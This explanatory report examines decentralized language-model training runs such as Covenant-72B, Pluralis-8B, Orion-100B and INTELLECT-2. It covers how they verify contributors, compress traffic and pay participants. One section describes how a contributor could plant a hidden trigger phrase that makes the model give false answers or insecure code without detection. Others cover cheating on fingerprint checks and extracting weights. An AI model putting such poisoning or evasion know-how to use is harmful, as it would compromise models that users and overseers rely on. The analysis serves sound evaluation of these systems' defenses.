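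Raw scores vary a lot from round to round, even when a node doesn't change its behavior. But when the validator compares several updates in the same round, their ranking is fairly stable. Gauntlet therefore feeds the rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for games with many players, and each node builds a rating over time. This lets the validator test only a few nodes per round.

A high rating does not prove that a node did its own work. Since all updates are public, a lazy participant could copy somebody else's, or register several times and submit one update under every name. To catch this, Gauntlet assigns each node its own portion of text in every round. The validator tests the node's update on that portion and on random text. An honest update should usually help more on the text that produced it. A copied one should do about equally well on both. The validator records +1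 when the assigned text benefits more and −1 when it does not, and keeps a running average, μ. For honest nodes μ rises above zero, and for copiers it hovers near zero. The final score is

PeerScore = μ × rating

so a copier with an excellent rating still ends up with almost nothing.

Tests that need less computation cover more of the nodes. An update must arrive on time and in the right format, and each node sends a few of its parameters so that the validator can check whether the node's copy of the model is out of sync. In the system Lidin and colleagues describe in 2025, each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, which leaves less than a quarter of its value after five failures. Payment depends on the square of the difference between a node's score and the lowest score, which favors a few strong nodes over many weak ones. If the lowest score is zero, splitting a large machine into two nodes with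 half the score each would halve the owner's pay (2 × ¼ = ½).

Gauntlet also has to stop a single node from dominating the average with a huge update. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the nodes rescaled every update to the same size before adding them up. For Covenant-72B, they scaled updates relative to the median size. A hostile node can still push the average in a bad direction, but no further than the other nodes do.

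### What Gauntlet can miss

After 20,000 rounds, the model from the smaller run scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, the same as a model trained conventionally for the same number of steps, and was within half a point of that model on two other tests. The comparison is loose because participants could use as much text as they liked, and the total is only an estimate of 100 to 200 billion tokens. In a simulation, the ratings also distinguished a node that processed twice as much text and one that had fallen three rounds behind, but neither node was trying to harm the model.

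Deliberate sabotage is harder to detect. The validator only checks whether an update lowers the loss on ordinary text. A participant could train honestly on the assigned portion and mix in examples that teach the model to give a false answer, or write insecure code, whenever a rare phrase appears. The phrase would almost never turn up in the validator's sample, so such an update could score well and earn money. One node's influence is limited in each round, but it could add up over thousands of rounds. Lidin and colleagues concede in the Gauntlet paper that some malicious behavior may go undetected, and that a bad update can enter the average before the node's score falls. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validators tested 5 nodes per round while 15 contributed to the model, so most updates were accepted based on the nodes' past behavior.

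Nothing here shows that anyone poisoned Covenant-72B, but good benchmark scores can't rule it out. They can't rule it out for a company's model either if outsiders can't inspect the training, though the company knows who had access. Gauntlet strengthens Epoch AI's case that cheating will not stop decentralized training networks from growing, at least when the problem is laziness or broken machines, but it does less against patient attackers with something to gain.

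Checking also means discarding some work. An average of 24.4 nodes submitted updates in each round, but only 16.9 nodes' updates were added to the model. Some of the other nodes failed a check, and some were spares that the organizers kept to replace nodes that left. If every active node had done a full share of the computing, about 30% of that computing would have been wasted.

The network also relied on central points. All updates passed through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. In the 2025 design, the validator with the most tokens at stake chose the list of contributing nodes and supplied the reference copy of the model.

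### The benchmarks

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained on conventional clusters, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and LLM360's K2, and with two earlier network-trained models, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience. Nous Research trained Consilience, which has 40 billion parameters, on its Psyche network with approved participants. The scores are percentages of correct answers, with no examples in the prompt.

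| | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | K2 | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Internet, open to all | One cluster | One cluster | Internet, approved nodes | Internet, approved nodes |
| Parameters | 72.7 billion | 70 billion | 65 billion | 10 billion | 40 billion |
| Tokens | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| Compute by the 6× rule (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ |
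| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 79.6 | 76.0 | 71.8 | 55.8 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.6 | 82.5 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 | 43.8 | 35.2 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 63.3 | 57.0 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 | 24.2 |

Covenant-72B is easily the best of the network-trained models. It scores higher than LLaMA-2-70B on two tests and lower on five, though it was trained with a little over half the compute. Compared with K2, it scores higher on three and lower on four. These results are respectable for a model trained on machines scattered over the internet, but LLaMA-2 came out in 2023 and K2 in 2024, and developers have since learned a good deal about choosing training text. Jack Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, an issue of his AI newsletter, judges that people would have enjoyed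 using such a model in 2023 or 2024 but that it looks dated in 2026. He also points out that the run used about 160 chips, while frontier developers use tens or hundreds of thousands.

The comparison is also uncontrolled, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, because the models differ in training text and in how they split words into tokens, among other things. Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU came from a short final stage of training on about 14 billion tokens of better text, more than a quarter of it instructions with answers. That stage raised its score from 62.5% to 67.1%. Before it, the model trailed both LLaMA-2-70B and K2. Lidin and colleagues suspect that differences in text and recipe, not decentralized training, explain the tests on which their model does worse. That is plausible, but the same differences may also explain the tests on which it does better.

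A chat version, which Covenant AI fine-tuned separately after the network run, had similarly mixed results. It scored higher than K2's chat version on following instructions (64.7% to 45.5%) and competition mathematics (26.3% to 19.1%), but lower on the grade-school problems in GSM8K (63.9% to 79.0%). On MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories, it came last of the four chat models tested, just behind the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

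Consilience used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but did worse on every test, which is a reason not to judge network runs by size. Its 24.2% on MMLU is no better than guessing, though its 63.7% on HellaSwag is far above chance, so the model had learned something. One possible cause is its training method, DeMo, which compresses updates heavily but has nodes exchange them after every step. In small experiments by Sarfi and colleagues, DeMo did worse than both DiLoCo and SparseLoCo. But those researchers were promoting a competing method, and Consilience also differed in its design and training text, so the cause remains open.

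### Who paid for the chips

Covenant AI did not have to buy or rent the participants' machines, because participants paid for their own hardware and earned tokens they could sell. The project ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that issues a token called TAO. Bittensor consists of "subnets", each devoted to one kind of work and each with its own token. Covenant AI says it operated three of them: Templar for pre-training, Basilica for computing power and Grail for post-training. On Templar, which was Subnet 3, validators posted Gauntlet's scores on the blockchain, and the protocol distributed newly issued tokens according to those scores.

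This solved a problem that volunteer projects face by giving people a reason to lend out expensive equipment for three months. It also kept spare participants waiting to join, because a place in the training run was worth money. Lidin and colleagues do not publish what participants earned or spent, so it is unknown whether the pay covered the cost of the chips.

The arrangement is vulnerable because it depends on token buyers' confidence. Covenant AI gives the model away under a permissive license, so the tokens' value comes largely from buyers who expect the network to become more valuable, not from sales of the model. A success can then bring in more money for the next run. According to *Breaking of the Covenant* in TAO Times, a newsletter that sides with Bittensor, the total value of Subnet 3's token rose from $20 million to $100 million after Covenant-72B. A loss of confidence has the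 opposite effect, and one occurred within weeks.

### The break with Bittensor

In April 2026 Covenant AI announced it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre". He accused Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder who co-wrote the Gauntlet paper, of controlling the network while claiming he no longer ran it. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, Dare alleged that Steeves had cut off the team's income by suspending emissions (the issue of new tokens) to Covenant AI's subnets. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* also reports his claim that Steeves timed large, visible token sales to pressure the company. Dare also said that Steeves had taken away the team's moderation rights and declared its infrastructure obsolete without consultation.

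Steeves replied the next day that he has no power to suspend emissions, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. He defended his right to buy and sell tokens, and said that someone in his position can't do so unnoticed. In TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*, an account from Bittensor's community, he accuses Dare of acting out of "malice and greed". Others in that community called the exit a "rug pull", in which founders sell their tokens and abandon the buyers. They put the sale at about $10 million, while TAO Times reports subnet tokens worth 37,000 TAO.

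BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, a report in the German cryptocurrency press, noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed Dare's accusations. Much of the case against Dare comes from outlets with a stake in Bittensor. Whoever is right, TAO lost 15% to 18% of its value on the day of the announcement, which cut the pay of everyone working on the network, and one company's departure left three subnets without the team that ran them. Steeves himself then proposed letting token holders choose who manages a subnet, or requiring subnet owners to lock up tokens, in effect admitting that the old rules had left too much to a few people.

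The model was not at risk, because Covenant AI had published the weights, including intermediate versions, and neither side can recall the copies that others have downloaded. It was less certain that a successor could be made. Covenant AI said it would continue decentralized training outside Bittensor and announce new projects. OpenAgents claims in *OAPN #3* that some of the people behind Templar's training have moved to its network, though it has an interest in saying so.

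Steeves kept Subnet 3. Four days after the exit, TAO Daily reported that he had rebuilt it under the name Teutonic, with a new training mechanism, and was promising a model with 1 trillion parameters. BlockEden.xyz puts the planned training time at roughly four weeks. If the model used all its parameters on every token and trained on the same amount of text as Covenant-72B, finishing in that time would require about 45 times the computing speed of the earlier run. A mixture-of-experts model would need less. No results from the trillion-parameter run appear to have been published.

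## Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B: one model divided among many machines

Every node in INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B kept a full copy of the model, so neither model could be larger than the smallest permitted node could hold. In *Orion-100B*, a 2026 account of a run by the start-up Macrocosmos, Cruz says a node like Covenant-72B's, with eight B200s, rents for about $50 an hour. Cruz also argues that adding nodes with full copies only speeds up training, because any node that can hold the model could in principle train it alone.

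With pipeline parallelism, each graphics card holds only some of a model's layers, so it can help train a model far too large for it to hold alone. But the nodes must exchange data for every piece of text they process.

### How text travels through the pipeline

Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B in May and June 2026. The model is a stack of 32 "blocks", each with a few layers, which Pluralis cut into seven stages. The first stage had six blocks and the table that turns tokens into numbers, the five middle stages had four blocks each, and the last stage had six blocks and the part that predicts the next token. Every node held one stage, and several nodes held copies of the same one. Avraham and colleagues describe how the system, Agora, processes a sequence of 4,096 tokens.

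1. A coordinating program, the "trainer", sends the sequence to a node in the opening stage. The trainer holds no parameters and needs no graphics card.
2. The node runs its blocks and returns the results, or activations, which consist of 5,120 numbers for each token.
3. The trainer passes the activations to a node in the next stage, and so on until the final stage computes the loss.
4. The trainer then visits the same nodes in reverse. Each one works out the gradient for its own parameters, keeps it, and returns the gradient that the preceding stage needs.

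A sequence occupies only one stage at a time, so Pluralis ran 745 trainers at once to keep all the stages busy. The trainers sent more work to faster nodes and skipped nodes that failed to respond. To save memory, nodes kept no activations between the forward and backward passes, so they had to repeat the forward calculation during the backward pass.

Training this way would be far too slow without compression. One uncompressed set of activations contains 4,096 × 5,120 × 32 ≈ 671 million bits, which takes 3.4 seconds to send at 200 Mbps. The nodes in the middle stages typically needed less than a third of a second to compute, so they would have been idle more than 90% of the time.

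### The square-cube law

Larger models make this problem easier. A model's width is the number of values that represent each token as it moves between blocks. For a fixed amount of text, doubling the width doubles the activations that a node must send but quadruples the computing in each block, because a block has about 12 × width² parameters. *ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026) credits this "square-cube law" to Ryabinin and colleagues (2023). The name refers to the case where the amount of text grows in proportion to the width, so traffic rises with the square of the width and computing with the cube.

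The table shows the effect for a stage of four blocks, using 32-bit activations and two operations per parameter in the forward pass.

| Width | Bits sent per token | Operations per token | Operations per bit sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,560 | 81,920 | 0.6 billion | 7,680 |
| 5,120 (Pluralis-8B) | 163,840 | 2.5 billion | 15,360 |
| 10,240 | 327,680 | 10.1 billion | 30,720 |

At a width of 5,120, a chip that performs 100 trillion operations per second would need a 6.5 Gbps link to send its results as fast as it produces them, but at 10,240 it would need only 3.3 Gbps. Compressing the activations 100-fold reduces these figures to 65 and 33 Mbps, within or close to the range of a home connection.

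Other difficulties grow with the model. A graphics card can hold only a limited number of blocks, so a larger model usually needs more stages, and each stage adds another round trip to the trainer. If each stage is larger instead, a new node must download more before it can help. Faster chips also need faster links. Avraham and colleagues conclude that scale favors pipelines overall, but they derive this from a calculation and have tested Agora only at about 1 and 8 billion parameters.

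### Compressing what passes between stages

Activations are harder to compress than pseudo-gradients. If a node leaves out part of a pseudo-gradient, it can send that part in a later round. But an error in an activation passes through all the remaining layers, and each further boundary between machines adds more error. Aboudib and colleagues note that rounding to 8 bits only halves the usual 16-bit traffic, and that earlier attempts to compress activations by passing them through a narrow layer badly slowed learning.

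Pluralis's solution, the subspace network, relies on the fact that a block adds something to its input and does not replace it. Pluralis restricts all these additions to the same small set of directions, so a node has to send only the amount of movement in each direction. If X stands for the activations, K for a part that both nodes already know, and U for the matrix that defines the k permitted directions, then

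sent: C = (X − K) × U
recovered: X = C × Uᵀ + K

Pluralis-8B used about 51 directions to represent activations of 5,120 numbers, which cut traffic 100-fold. A transfer at 200 Mbps would then take about 0.03 seconds instead of 3.4. Pluralis calls the method lossless because the receiving node recovers the activations exactly, apart from rounding. But the method still restricts the model, which has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while an unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion.

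Macrocosmos instead trains a small encoder on the sending side of each boundary and a decoder on the receiving side. Its method, ResBM, also keeps an uninterrupted path through the model for a few of the numbers, because earlier bottlenecks seem to have failed by blocking that path. Aboudib and colleagues report 128-fold compression without a significant loss in learning speed. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), a paper on Macrocosmos's training system, describes an early test with the same ratio. Sending 32 numbers instead of 2,048 is a 64-fold reduction, and the other factor of two comes from measuring against 32-bit numbers, so the compression is 64-fold compared with 16-bit activations. The test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and at most 400 million tokens.

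### The Pluralis-8B run

Nodes with copies of the same stage must also exchange data to keep those copies similar, and compressing activations doesn't reduce this traffic. In an earlier Pluralis run called Node-0, which trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on about 1,700 consumer graphics cards, nodes averaged their gradients before every update. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that some nodes reached only 10% of their peers in a round.

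The Pluralis-8B team averaged the parameters themselves, which change slowly, so an average that arrives late is still useful. Every 20 steps, the nodes in a stage averaged 5% of their parameters in the background, so covering all of them took 400 steps. Each node then added the difference between the average and its own value from when averaging began, which kept the changes from its local training in the meantime. For example, if a parameter was 1.00 when averaging began, the average was 0.90, and local training had since moved the parameter to 1.02, the new value was 1.02 + (0.90 − 1.00) = 0.92.

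The run lasted 40 days, from May 14 to June 23, 2026, and covered 500 billion tokens. Avraham and colleagues put the training compute at 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, about half as much as INTELLECT-1 and a sixteenth as much as Covenant-72B. Over the run, 330 contributor nodes took part, but Pluralis admitted only about 60 at a time. Nodes joined 669 times, including returns, and left 607 times. When many left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps.

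More people wanted to help than the run's cap allowed. Pluralis counted requests to join from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208 of the addresses at least once. Half of those 208 waited more than 5.8 hours. Pluralis chose to set the cap, in part because extra copies of a stage make averaging slower and more likely to fail.

The hardware was much more accessible than Covenant-72B's. A contributor needed one graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, and 55% of the nodes had an RTX 4090 or 5090, which are gaming cards. Another 22% used the L40S, a data-center card. A node also needed at least 80 gigabytes of main memory and a 200 Mbps download speed. The median node had 504 gigabytes and 703 Mbps, so many of the gaming cards were probably in servers with good connections rather than typical home computers. Avraham and colleagues estimate that in the worst case a node would have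 to send 113 to 186 Mbps, or about two to three times a typical home upload speed.

Agora processed about 170,000 tokens per second for most of the run. Avraham and colleagues measured efficiency by dividing this speed by the combined rated speed of all the graphics cards. Agora's efficiency was 63% of that for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, on a centralized H100 cluster. That is good for such a mixed network, but the network was small. By the same measure, about 26 H100s in one building would have matched its speed.

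Once a node met the minimum bandwidth, distance mattered more than extra bandwidth. Nodes with delays of 60–80 milliseconds processed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest delays, while nodes with more bandwidth processed no more than the others. Hardware explains part of the 40% gap, because many of the nearby nodes used L40S cards and none of the most distant ones did.

The quality of the model is harder to judge. Avraham and colleagues compare its training loss with that of a run on a dedicated cluster, which did slightly better. But the cluster run covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. It also used the same compressed design and partial averaging, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable machines but not the effect of those two changes. The learning-rate schedule was set for 154,900 steps, enough for about 1.3 trillion tokens. When the run ended, the learning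 rate was still above 60% of its peak, so the model missed the later part of training, when a lower learning rate usually improves the result.

### Unequal machines and failed averages

Avraham and colleagues tested how much disorder Agora could tolerate on a model with about 1 billion parameters. In one experiment, they slowed the connections of some nodes until the fastest processed about 10 times as much text as the slowest. Nodes joined and left about 87 times each. The loss generally followed that of a run with equal, permanent nodes. The team then added 36 nodes with long delays, and some rounds of averaging took more than four and a half minutes. Learning slowed, then recovered after seven of those nodes shut themselves down.

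In a second experiment, every node did the same amount of work, but some repeatedly failed to complete the averaging. Learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the expected nodes took part in it, and sped up again once the faulty nodes were gone. Pluralis therefore programmed nodes to leave after two failures in any three rounds. The 85% threshold comes from one small model and may differ for a larger one.

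The team also tested having different nodes handle the forward and backward passes for the same text. Copies of a stage drift apart between averaging rounds, so the second node calculates a gradient for activations it would not have produced. After about 8,000 steps, the loss was about 0.4 higher than when the same node did both passes. This limits how freely the trainers can redirect work around a node that disappears.

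These experiments are good evidence that a pipeline can cope with slow and unreliable nodes. But they tested a narrow range of conditions, since all the nodes used L40S cards and differed only in their connections, and no one used a node to try to damage the model.

### What Pluralis ran itself

Pluralis describes the run as permissionless, but Avraham and colleagues also write that it "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Contributors could run machines only in the five middle stages. Pluralis ran 44 of the about 104 machines: all 8 in the opening stage, all 16 in the final stage, and 4 in each middle stage. If the cards in the middle stages were about equally fast on average, Pluralis and the contributors each supplied roughly half of the total computing power.

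Only Pluralis's nodes calculated the averages, because an unreliable node in that role would affect every other node in its stage. Pluralis also stored the copies of each stage that new contributors downloaded, and assigned text to the trainers. A central service called the Authorizer checked each applicant's hardware and software, assigned it to a stage and issued a credential that expired unless renewed. Pluralis could therefore remove a participant by not renewing its credential.

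The network had less protection against cheating than Covenant-72B's. Gauntlet's test of each update requires a validator with the whole model, but an ordinary participant in a pipeline has only one stage. Agora instead relies on identifying participants and checking that their software is unmodified. Snewin calls Node-0's similar software check weak and says Pluralis would eventually need to verify each stage's work and make training robust to malicious nodes.

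In June 2025, Macrocosmos opened a pipeline for a 15-billion-parameter model to anyone on Bittensor. According to Cruz, overload and attacks brought it down almost immediately. The company then spent most of a year on controlled experiments with a model one-tenth that size.

### Orion-100B: large but barely trained

Orion-100B, from mid-2026, shows that a pipeline can hold a much larger model. Macrocosmos divided its 90 blocks into 16 stages and ran three copies of each stage, using a total of 48 A100 chips in five US data centers. The A100 is two generations older than the B200. ResBM cut each transfer from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes, which takes about 0.02 seconds to send at the median upload speed of 856 Mbps, down from 1.3 seconds.

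Cruz reports that, excluding pauses for synchronization, the chips trained on average about 65% as fast as they would have in one data center, and 82% as fast during the best six hours. Each cycle had 100 minutes of training and 22 minutes of uploading and merging parameters, so the chips were training about 82% of the time. With the pauses included, the run averaged about 53% of data-center speed (0.65 × 0.82). Cruz expects that synchronizing a tenth as often would nearly eliminate the pauses without affecting quality, but this was not tested on Orion-100B.

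At 53% of the speed, the scattered chips save money only if they cost less than 53% as much to rent. Cruz says they cost "a fraction as much" and puts a complete copy of the model, on 16 rented A100s, at $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a Covenant-class node of eight B200s. But at the chips' rated speeds, the eight B200s can do about 3.6 times as much computing as the 16 A100s, so they are cheaper per operation. Orion's advantage is that a participant can join with a single A100, which costs about $1.25 an hour.

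The run stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens, for reasons of cost. A common rule of thumb calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 2 trillion for a model of this size. At Orion-100B's reported speed of 9,000 tokens per second, that would take

2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 9,000 ≈ 222 million seconds ≈ 7 years

or about eight and a half years with the pauses. To finish in three months without any pauses, Macrocosmos would need nearly 1,400 A100s, assuming that speed rose in proportion to their number. At $1.25 per chip-hour, the chips would cost about $3.7 million. That is not an impossible sum, but a network of that size would have dozens of copies of each stage to keep in step, and Orion-100B had three.

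Macrocosmos trained Orion-100B on identical machines rented from several providers, so the network was also not open. Cruz calls the run a viability test and plans to add mixed hardware as well as machines that their owners can reclaim at short notice, untrusted participants and, finally, consumer computers.

### Why "largest" says little

Macrocosmos says Orion-100B is, to its knowledge, the largest training run over the open internet. A year earlier, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had claimed in *DiLoCoX* that theirs was the first decentralized training framework to work with more than 100 billion parameters; their model had 107 billion. The researchers came from China Mobile and Zero Gravity Labs, the company behind the 0G blockchain.

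DiLoCoX combines a pipeline with DiLoCo. In the layout that Qi and colleagues illustrate, each cluster holds a complete pipeline, and only pseudo-gradients cross the slow links between clusters. The nodes average one round's pseudo-gradients while they train on the next, so they don't have to wait. They also compress the pseudo-gradients using both 4-bit rounding and a low-rank approximation, which replaces a large table of numbers with the product of two thin ones.

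The test used 160 chips and 4,000 training steps. *DiLoCoX*, 0G's blog post about the work, acknowledges that the run was a proof of concept and that software simulated the 1 Gbps connections. The results show the downside of each shortcut.

| Method | Final loss | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exchange after every step | 3.90 | 10.4 |
| DiLoCoX without compression | 4.02 | 1,168 |
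| DiLoCoX without overlapping training and communication | 4.15 | 2,197 |
| Full DiLoCoX | 4.20 | 3,728 |

The model's loss is 0.30 higher, which means its perplexity is about 35% higher. That is a substantial difference for a language model, though Qi and colleagues describe the drop in quality as negligible. The 357-fold gain in speed is relative to a method that nobody would use on such slow links. Even at 3,728 tokens per second, training on 2 trillion tokens would take 17 years.

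Comparing the amount of training in each run gives a very different order from comparing parameters.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCoX-107B | 107 billion | 4,000 steps only | – | – |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 0.01 | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 15 | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 100 | 6 × 10²² |
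| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 58 | 3.1 × 10²² |

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used about 700 times less compute. The parameter count shows how large a model the machines can hold and exchange data for, but a model learns only by processing text. Neither the Orion-100B nor the DiLoCoX-107B training run produced a usable model. In spring 2026, 0G said it was retraining DiLoCoX-107B on more data, with community participation, and would publish the weights afterward.

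### Paying contributors with a model nobody can copy

Pluralis also divides its models to give users a reason to pay for them. *Unextractable Protocol Models*, a Pluralis paper, notes that the largest training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Volunteers won't cover that, so contributors need a way to recover their costs. Covenant AI paid its contributors in tokens, but Pluralis wants to pay its own from what users spend on the finished model.

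Contributors can't recover the cost of training by charging users if anyone can copy the model. Suppose a network spends $100 million on training and sets its prices to earn that back. A rival with the same weights has no training costs, so it can charge just enough to cover the cost of running the model. Users move to the cheaper service, and the contributors lose their money. Anyone who foresees this would prefer to let others train the model and take a copy afterward. If enough people reason this way, the model never gets trained, which is known as the free-rider problem. It arises because an open-weight model isn't what economists call "excludable", meaning that its producers can't keep out those who don't pay.

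Dividing a model into stages prevents casual copying, but a determined attacker could collect every stage by repeatedly rejoining under a new name and copying one stage each time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* describes how to stop this by periodically changing the stages in ways that cancel out. In a much simplified example, one stage multiplies its input by 2 and the next by 3, so together they multiply by 6. The network then makes two changes.

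| | First stage | Second stage | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| After change 1 (×5, ÷5) | 10 | 0.6 | 6 |
| After change 2 (×4, ÷4) | 40 | 0.15 | 6 |

Someone who copies the first stage after change 1 and the second after change 2 gets 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, which is useless. The real method replaces the 5 and the 4 with random matrices, which the nodes discard after use.

Because an attacker can bridge neighboring changes, they need a copy of every stage from within three consecutive periods. If they control a share p of the nodes, and the model has S stages with R copies of each, their chance of success over T periods is about

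(T − 2) × (3pR)^S

as long as 3pR is small. With 7 stages, 10 copies of each, 1,000 periods and 0.1% of the nodes, the chance is about 1 in 46 million. But the protection disappears quickly as the attacker grows. With 5% of the nodes, the exact formula gives a chance of about 18% in each window of three periods, and success becomes almost certain over the whole run. More copies of each stage also help the attacker, although a network needs them to grow. The paper suggests keeping each participant in the same stage, which would help if the network could recognize people who return under new names.

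An attacker could also collect mismatched stages and train them until they worked together. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, this took at least 60% of the compute needed to train from scratch. Distillation is another way around the protection, since it requires only the model's answers.

The researchers tested the method only in simulations on single machines, so it remains unproven in a real network. Their training tests used an optimizer called Muon, while Pluralis-8B used AdamW. Aboudib and colleagues found that models trained with Muon are harder to compress, so combining unextractable weights with compressed activations may be difficult. Pluralis itself must have had the full weights, since it ran nodes in all seven stages and stored copies of them, although Avraham and colleagues say that no single party in Agora ever does.

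If the method worked at scale, the network would train a model that is not open-weight. Avraham and colleagues speak of a path to "open-source frontier training", and the code and data could be public. But no one could download the model, run it offline or modify it without the network's cooperation. *Unextractable Protocol Models* also concedes that no one could inspect or disable the weights, which would suit people who want to run harmful services without fear of a takedown.

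Users of an unextractable model would always depend on the network because they couldn't keep their own copy. The model would stop working if the last nodes holding any one of its stages went offline. By contrast, when Covenant AI left Bittensor, anyone who had downloaded Covenant-72B could keep using it.

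## INTELLECT-2 and Hermes 4.3: further training of existing open-weight models

A network can skip pre-training if a richer developer has already released a suitable model. Prime Intellect did this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, which started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Nous Research did the same with Hermes 4.3, which started from a model by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. That left post-training, which usually takes far less compute than pre-training. One kind of post-training, reinforcement learning, also suits scattered machines unusually well.

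### Learning from the model's own answers

In pre-training, a model learns to imitate existing text, whereas in reinforcement learning it writes its own answers and a program rewards the good ones. INTELLECT-2 was trained with a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning method, on 285,000 math and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

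1. The current model wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems, or 4,096 answers in all.
2. A program compared each math answer with the known solution, or ran the code against a set of tests. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. Code that passed only some of the tests earned nothing, so the model could not profit from memorizing a few of them.
3. Each reward r was compared with the others for the same problem, which gives the answer's "advantage": A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
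4. The update made the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem provides no training signal. Prime Intellect discarded such groups and kept generating answers until it had a full batch of groups with nonzero advantages.

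Generating answers is easy to divide among distant machines. Each node needs a recent copy of the weights but nothing from the other nodes, and it sends back only text, a few tens of kilobytes for an answer of 10,000 tokens. Most of the traffic is updated weights sent to the nodes, which suits home connections because they download much faster than they upload. At median American speeds, a home would need about 26 minutes to download INTELLECT-2's 62 gigabytes of weights, but two hours to upload them. Generating also takes less memory than training because the node stores no gradients or optimizer records, though holding the weights would still take at least three gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each.

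Prime Intellect let nodes answer with weights from two or more rounds earlier. Otherwise, the training chips would have spent much of their time idle, waiting after every round for new weights to reach the nodes and for new answers to come back. In a preliminary test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a delay of up to four rounds made no visible difference to the rewards.

The timings in *INTELLECT-2* show why a two-round delay was enough. Sending the weights to all nodes took 14 minutes on average, and collecting enough checked answers took another 22 to 29, for a total of 36 to 43 minutes. Each training round took 21 or 22 minutes, so two rounds took about as long as the wait.

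### How much the outside machines did

More than 800 nodes generated answers for INTELLECT-2, according to Epoch AI, and the generating side used about four times as much compute as the training side. This is partly because a model generates its answer one token at a time, and a chip has to read the weights from memory again for each token. The discarded groups of answers also took compute to generate. *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) cites similar proportions for recent large runs, in which 80% to 84% of the chips generated answers.

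The fourfold ratio probably describes the machines' capacity better than the number of operations they performed. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, so if the nodes had performed four times as many operations as the trainer, they would have generated about 12 tokens for every one used in training.

Prime Intellect controlled the cluster that ran the training, the relay servers that passed on the weights, the validators that checked the answers and the program that assigned the work. Strangers could contribute to INTELLECT-2 only by generating answers. Unlike participants in Covenant-72B, they did not change the model directly.

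This made cheating easier to control. A node might cheat to save money by running a smaller model, or one with its numbers rounded to fewer bits. Prime Intellect's checking method, TOPLOC, has each node record a fingerprint of the model's internal results every 32 tokens. A validator then runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the results with the fingerprints. Checking is up to 100 times as fast as generating because the validator can process all the tokens at once. It also needs to check only a random sample of answers. Recording the fingerprints slowed the nodes by about 1%. Other rules stopped nodes from choosing easy problems or cutting answers short.

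Fanucci and El Hassani point out that TOPLOC checks the model's internal results but not whether a node sampled its tokens correctly. *INTELLECT-2* describes a separate test for that, which looks for a suspicious number of improbable tokens. The nodes also ran the programming tests themselves. The published check on the scores they reported tests whether those scores fall within permitted bounds, so a node might have reported a failed program as a success.

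### A small gain over QwQ-32B

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

The 2.2-point gain was small, equal to less than one problem on a 30-problem AIME exam set. The slight drop in instruction following probably came from training only on math and code. Prime Intellect also wanted users to be able to set the length of the model's reasoning, so it deducted 0.3 from the reward for every 1,000 tokens above or below the requested length. The model did not learn to match the requested length during the run.

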